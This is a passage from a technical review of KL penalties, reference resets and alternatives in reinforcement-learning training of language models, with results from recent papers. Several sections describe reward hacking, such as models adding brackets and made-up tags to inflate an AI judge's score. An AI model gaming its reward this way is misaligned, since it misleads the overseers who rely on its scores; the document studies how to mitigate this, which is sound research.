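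In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation, and train against it. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.8 and χ² = 1, their bound guarantees a true gain of 0.28, compared with 0.25 from the earlier bound. Both bounds guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, so the new one changes only the size of the guaranteed gain. In five environments, their method had better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty.

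### Exploits that the reference already uses

Even an ideal KL penalty can't correct a flaw that doesn't affect the reward. If an automatic checker gives the same reward to a correct answer and to an exploit, their relative odds are the same under the tilted policy as under the reference, for every β.

Staying close to the base model can be better or worse than training without a penalty. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made exploits rarer than in the base model. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. Under other conditions, the learner came to rely entirely on exploits, so keeping the base model's mix would have been much better.

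The penalty also slightly discourages the removal of bad responses. If 1% of the tilted policy's responses are harmful, dropping them and scaling up the rest lowers the regularised objective by β log(1/0.99), or about 0.01β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that some loss of this kind is unavoidable near the optimum. Although the loss is small, removing the harmful responses requires some other training signal.

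Other methods try to make the reward more accurate for the responses the learner is moving towards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the gradient is small, because reward models tend to be more accurate there, and finds that reference resets have a similar effect. Gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty in its experiments. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a language model to review the learner's responses during training and write new penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seems to score highly. On clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties let training continue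 for longer and gave better results.

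## In long training runs, should the reference be kept, reset or dropped?

Developers now use thousands of steps of reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, often on problems whose answers software can check. During such long training, a model can move far from its starting point. Developers can keep the original model as the reference, replace it from time to time with a recent copy of the learner, or remove the KL penalty. They have trained strong models both with resets and without the penalty, but few experiments vary only the reference.

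### Resets in reasoning runs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model using GRPO with β = 0.001, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Training lasted 10,400 steps, and the latest policy became the new reference every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a model can improve a great deal under resets, but not how much of the improvement the resets caused.

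Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets on a much smaller model in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from R1's responses, and trained it using GRPO with β = 0.0001 on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction-following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, split into eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first run, validation scores fell, and continuing it led to a sharp drop on programming problems. Scores improved again after the team reset the reference and resumed with the same settings.

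Average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong tags. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, and in later runs the team changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt. The experiment therefore supports the restart procedure as a whole but doesn't show how much resetting the reference contributed.

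The same team had introduced resets in an earlier paper, *ProRL* (2025), where they argued that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and leaves little room for further learning. This is surprising at β = 0.0001, because a response's KL would have to reach 10,000 nats, or more than 1.2 nats per token over 8,000 tokens, before the penalty matched a reward of 1. The k3 estimator, which they put in the loss, may explain this. If the learner samples a token that is 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the learner, that token alone adds about 1 to the penalty. A few such tokens could produce the sudden jumps in KL that the team saw, even if most of the response had changed little.

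A penalty towards a periodically reset reference can also slow a change that the reward encourages too strongly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that favours shorter reasoning. A model that shortens its reasoning too fast can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. The penalty makes the change gradual, and resetting the reference avoids tying the model to its original length.

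### Recipes without a penalty

DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, has no KL penalty, and several later recipes followed its example. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the developers of these recipes argue that models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning, so a penalty would hinder a change they want. The paper's NVIDIA team replies that this mostly applies to base models with no supervised training. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, and they found that a small penalty kept its training more stable.

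The RLHF Book notes that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". It also describes an experiment from *TMax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe had none. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, covered earlier, mathematics scores also fell as β rose.

Sources disagree about whether Kimi K2 was trained with a KL penalty. The RLHF Book lists it among models trained with no penalty and no reference, while a 2026 paper on gradient regularisation lists it among those that kept a KL penalty. K2's squared loss penalises movement away from the policy that generated the data but not from a fixed model, so both descriptions are understandable.

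This kind of penalty matters more as agents take on longer tasks. In agent training, part of a response may come from an older copy of the learner, and the software that generates text can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. The TMax team found no instability in tasks with fewer than five model turns, but increasing instability beyond ten. They concluded that drift from the sampler, rather than from the original model, made training fail. Newer methods therefore exclude tokens from the gradient when the sampler and the learner assign them probabilities that differ too much.

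### An anchor to the latest samples

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested GRPO without such an anchor. Small transformers, trained from scratch, had to reverse a sequence of zeros and ones. They earned a reward only if every token was right, which happens by chance once in 128 attempts for seven tokens and once in 1,024 for ten. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, with eight attempts at each of 100 prompts per episode. The table gives the share of wrong sequences at the end of training, averaged over 20 seeds.

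| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO, no KL | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Target policy optimisation | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

Without the penalty, GRPO's error could rise during training. These models had no pretrained reference, so the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the samples. The result therefore supports limiting each update, as mirror descent does, but is not evidence for or against keeping a fixed reference in a long run.

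Target policy optimisation limits how far the model can move on each batch by giving it a target to match. It standardises the rewards in each group of responses, multiplies each response's current probability by the exponential of its standardised reward, and trains the model to match the result. If one of eight equally likely responses is correct, the target raises its share of the group's probability from 12.5% to about 75%. The gradient disappears once the model reaches the target, so repeated updates on the same batch can't keep raising that share. Without the current probabilities in the target, the method failed on more than 99% of ten-token sequences.

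In another test, Kaddour removed every group of attempts that had all earned the same reward. GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, even though such groups don't show which responses are better. Training made four passes over each batch, and Kaddour suggests that in the later passes these groups pulled the policy back towards the one that had generated the samples.

Target policy optimisation also worked on language models. On graph-colouring puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it reached a score of about 0.96 out of 1, while with GRPO the model scored close to zero for 300 steps. On easier school mathematics, the two methods ended at similar accuracy.

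### Resets against a weaker penalty

The most detailed test of resets is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts using learned reward models. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges and trained the proxy reward model on its preferences on about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They tuned β separately for each method. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reset every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one.

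| Model | Supervised only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resetting the reference improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and made almost no difference to the fourth. No fixed β matched resetting on Pythia 1B, even when the researchers compared policies at the same KL from the initial model.

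In theory, i exact rounds with resets give the same result as a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/i, so weakening the penalty should work as well as resetting. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i. This schedule beat a constant β but didn't match resets. They also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which under exact optimisation would give the same policy after five rounds. After about five rounds, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

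Unfinished rounds can explain the difference. If the earlier rounds had all reached their exact optima, the gradient in round i with resets would be i times the gradient with the schedule. When they stop short, the two methods have different targets. Resetting adds the proxy reward once more to whatever policy the learner has actually reached, while the schedule applies the reward i times to the original model, even for responses whose probability has hardly changed.

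Suppose the reward model scores a bad response 1 higher than an ordinary one, but the learner's odds between the two haven't changed after four rounds. In the fifth round at β = 0.3, the target with resets multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^(1/0.3), or 28, while the schedule's target multiplies them by e^(5/0.3), or about 17 million. Ackermann and colleagues similarly explain that the reset penalty keeps the learner close to the policies it found in the previous round, for which the reward model was accurate, while a scheduled β doesn't.

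The estimator may also contribute. The experiments used the TRL library's standard KL loss, k3, so the penalty followed the gradient of the forward KL. Using i resets is equivalent to using β/i only for reverse KL. In the three-response example from the first section, five exact rounds with a forward-KL penalty at β = 0.5 reduce the bad response's probability to 0.06%, while a fixed reference at β = 0.1 leaves it at almost 1%. With this estimator, resets and the schedule would therefore produce different policies even if every round were exact.

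### Flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by leading the learner to flatter regions, where a small change in its parameters hardly affects the reward. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew suddenly after each reset and the reward climbed quickly. The gradient shrank only after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, so did the sharpness of the reward (the largest drop in reward among 32 small random changes to the parameters) and the reward model's error on the learner's current summaries.

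Their theory assumes that similar responses have similar true quality. If the reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, it must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the true rewards of nearly identical responses differ by at most 0.5, but 10% of the pairs that the learner produces are nearly identical and have scores more than 3 apart. The reward model's average loss is then at least 0.02 above the lowest possible. A learner at a flat maximum produces fewer of these pairs. However, the proof covers Gaussian policies over continuous actions, and distance between two texts is hard to define. A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, which this method wouldn't detect.

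If the theory is right, rounds should continue after the reward levels off. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds generally gave a higher gold score at the same KL, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, resetting every 10 steps was fastest, because the learner had the exact reward and so there was no benefit in waiting for the gradient to shrink.

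Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which steers the policy directly towards flat regions. To estimate how this length changes, the software takes a small trial step along the gradient, recomputes the gradient and compares the two. This increases the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues compared all the methods using Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the results.

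| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets were no better than a fixed reference overall. The runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped earlier, so they may have had time for only a few resets. The researchers repeated the process for the 1.5B model with two more reward models. With the most accurate of the three, resets did best, winning 42.4% of comparisons against 38.5% for a fixed reference. With the other two, resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference. The evidence that resets have a large advantage therefore comes mainly from the summarisation task.

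### Checked answers and judged answers

The same paper shows how much the need for a penalty depends on the reward. Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs a rule checked the final answer, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored the solution after being given the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on the test problems. The 0.5B model began at 3.0% and the 1.5B model at 37.5%.

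| Reward and model | No penalty | KL, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and hardly affected the larger model. When a language model judged the answers, training without a penalty left the larger model almost unable to answer correctly. Models trained this way learned to add brackets and made-up tags that raised the judge's score. The researchers didn't tune β for these runs, and their value of 0.05 is 50 times DeepSeek's, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less with the rule-based reward.

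Even with a reliable check, training can favour easy questions at the expense of hard ones. On the harder MATH problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy on the most difficult questions from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps. Over the next 750 steps, accuracy on these questions fell to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest rose slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the most difficult questions reached 16.2%.

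DeepSeek limited its exposure to learned rewards in a different way. It trained reasoning with rule-based rewards only, because it had seen models exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. The final stage of training for R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

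### Other ways to follow the learner

Some methods move the learner back instead of moving the reference forward. Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) keeps a running average of the learner's parameters. After a set number of steps, this average replaces the learner, and a new average starts from the original model. Each reset therefore moves the learner part of the way back to its starting point, whereas resetting the reference to the current learner keeps all the drift so far.

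Trust-region DPO, from Gorbatovski and colleagues, updates the reference during training. They proposed it because DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, including the preferred one. After a reset, all log-ratios return to zero, so DPO starts pushing the same pairs apart again. In the summarisation results above, updating the reference changed DPO's win rate by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help DPO less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

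*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with corrections. The original model receives the question and the learner's response, and must copy the response if it is good or make the smallest change that fixes it. The learner trains to produce the corrected version only if that version earns a higher reward. In one example, the original model fixed an indexing error in a program, which raised the program's reward from −0.3 to 1. As the learner improves, fewer corrections earn a higher reward than its own responses, so the constraint gradually weakens.

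They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO on conversation and on programming. With a fixed KL penalty, progress levelled off. With no constraint, reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, which is a moving constraint, reward kept rising while the KL from the original model grew. The setup favours the moving constraint, because they deliberately chose a learning rate high enough that PPO began to collapse with a default KL penalty, although they did then tune β for the fixed penalty.

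They also compared the refiner with DAPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. Its average score on four Python tests was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner, which took 48% more training time. They list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for DAPO, so the baseline may not have been DAPO in its usual form. The refiner also provides corrected solutions as extra training examples, which may explain some of the gain.

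### What a fixed anchor protects

Without a penalty, the objective no longer refers to the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this allows catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that forgetting closely tracked the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. The RLHF Book reports that this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

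They also found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised training that reaches the same performance on the new task. This is because the learner trains on its own responses, which favours solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. The RLHF Book cites Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on a navigation task and then changed how the directions were worded. Accuracy under the new wording rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning, but fell to 1.3% after supervised training.

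Dropping the penalty is therefore less dangerous than it might seem, at least while the samples are fresh. But this tendency doesn't cap drift, which can keep growing as training continues. A KL penalty isn't a complete safeguard either, since InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks fell despite it.

Forgetting can be hard to identify after a long run. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 83.3% for the final R1. But R1-Zero started from a base model that had never had supervised training in following instructions, so the low score doesn't show that it forgot anything. DeepSeek improved instruction following and language consistency in R1 with supervised examples and new rewards, including one for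 reasoning in a single language.

Output diversity is easier to track during training. The NVIDIA team measured the entropy of the model's outputs under GRPO. Without a KL penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Low entropy also slows learning, because more groups of responses earn identical rewards. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the fall, as did DAPO's looser upper limit on clipping, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Developers can therefore preserve some diversity without a reference, though the team used both methods in its final recipe.

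Resets protect less against drift from the original model than a fixed reference does, because after each reset the penalty no longer counts earlier changes. If each round reaches its exact optimum and rewards are normally distributed, the KL from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds, so five rounds produce 25 times the KL of one. Rare solutions can also disappear gradually. If a solution's probability halved in each of the 26 stretches of DeepSeek's run, it would fall by a factor of 67 million overall, although it would never be less than half its value under the current reference.
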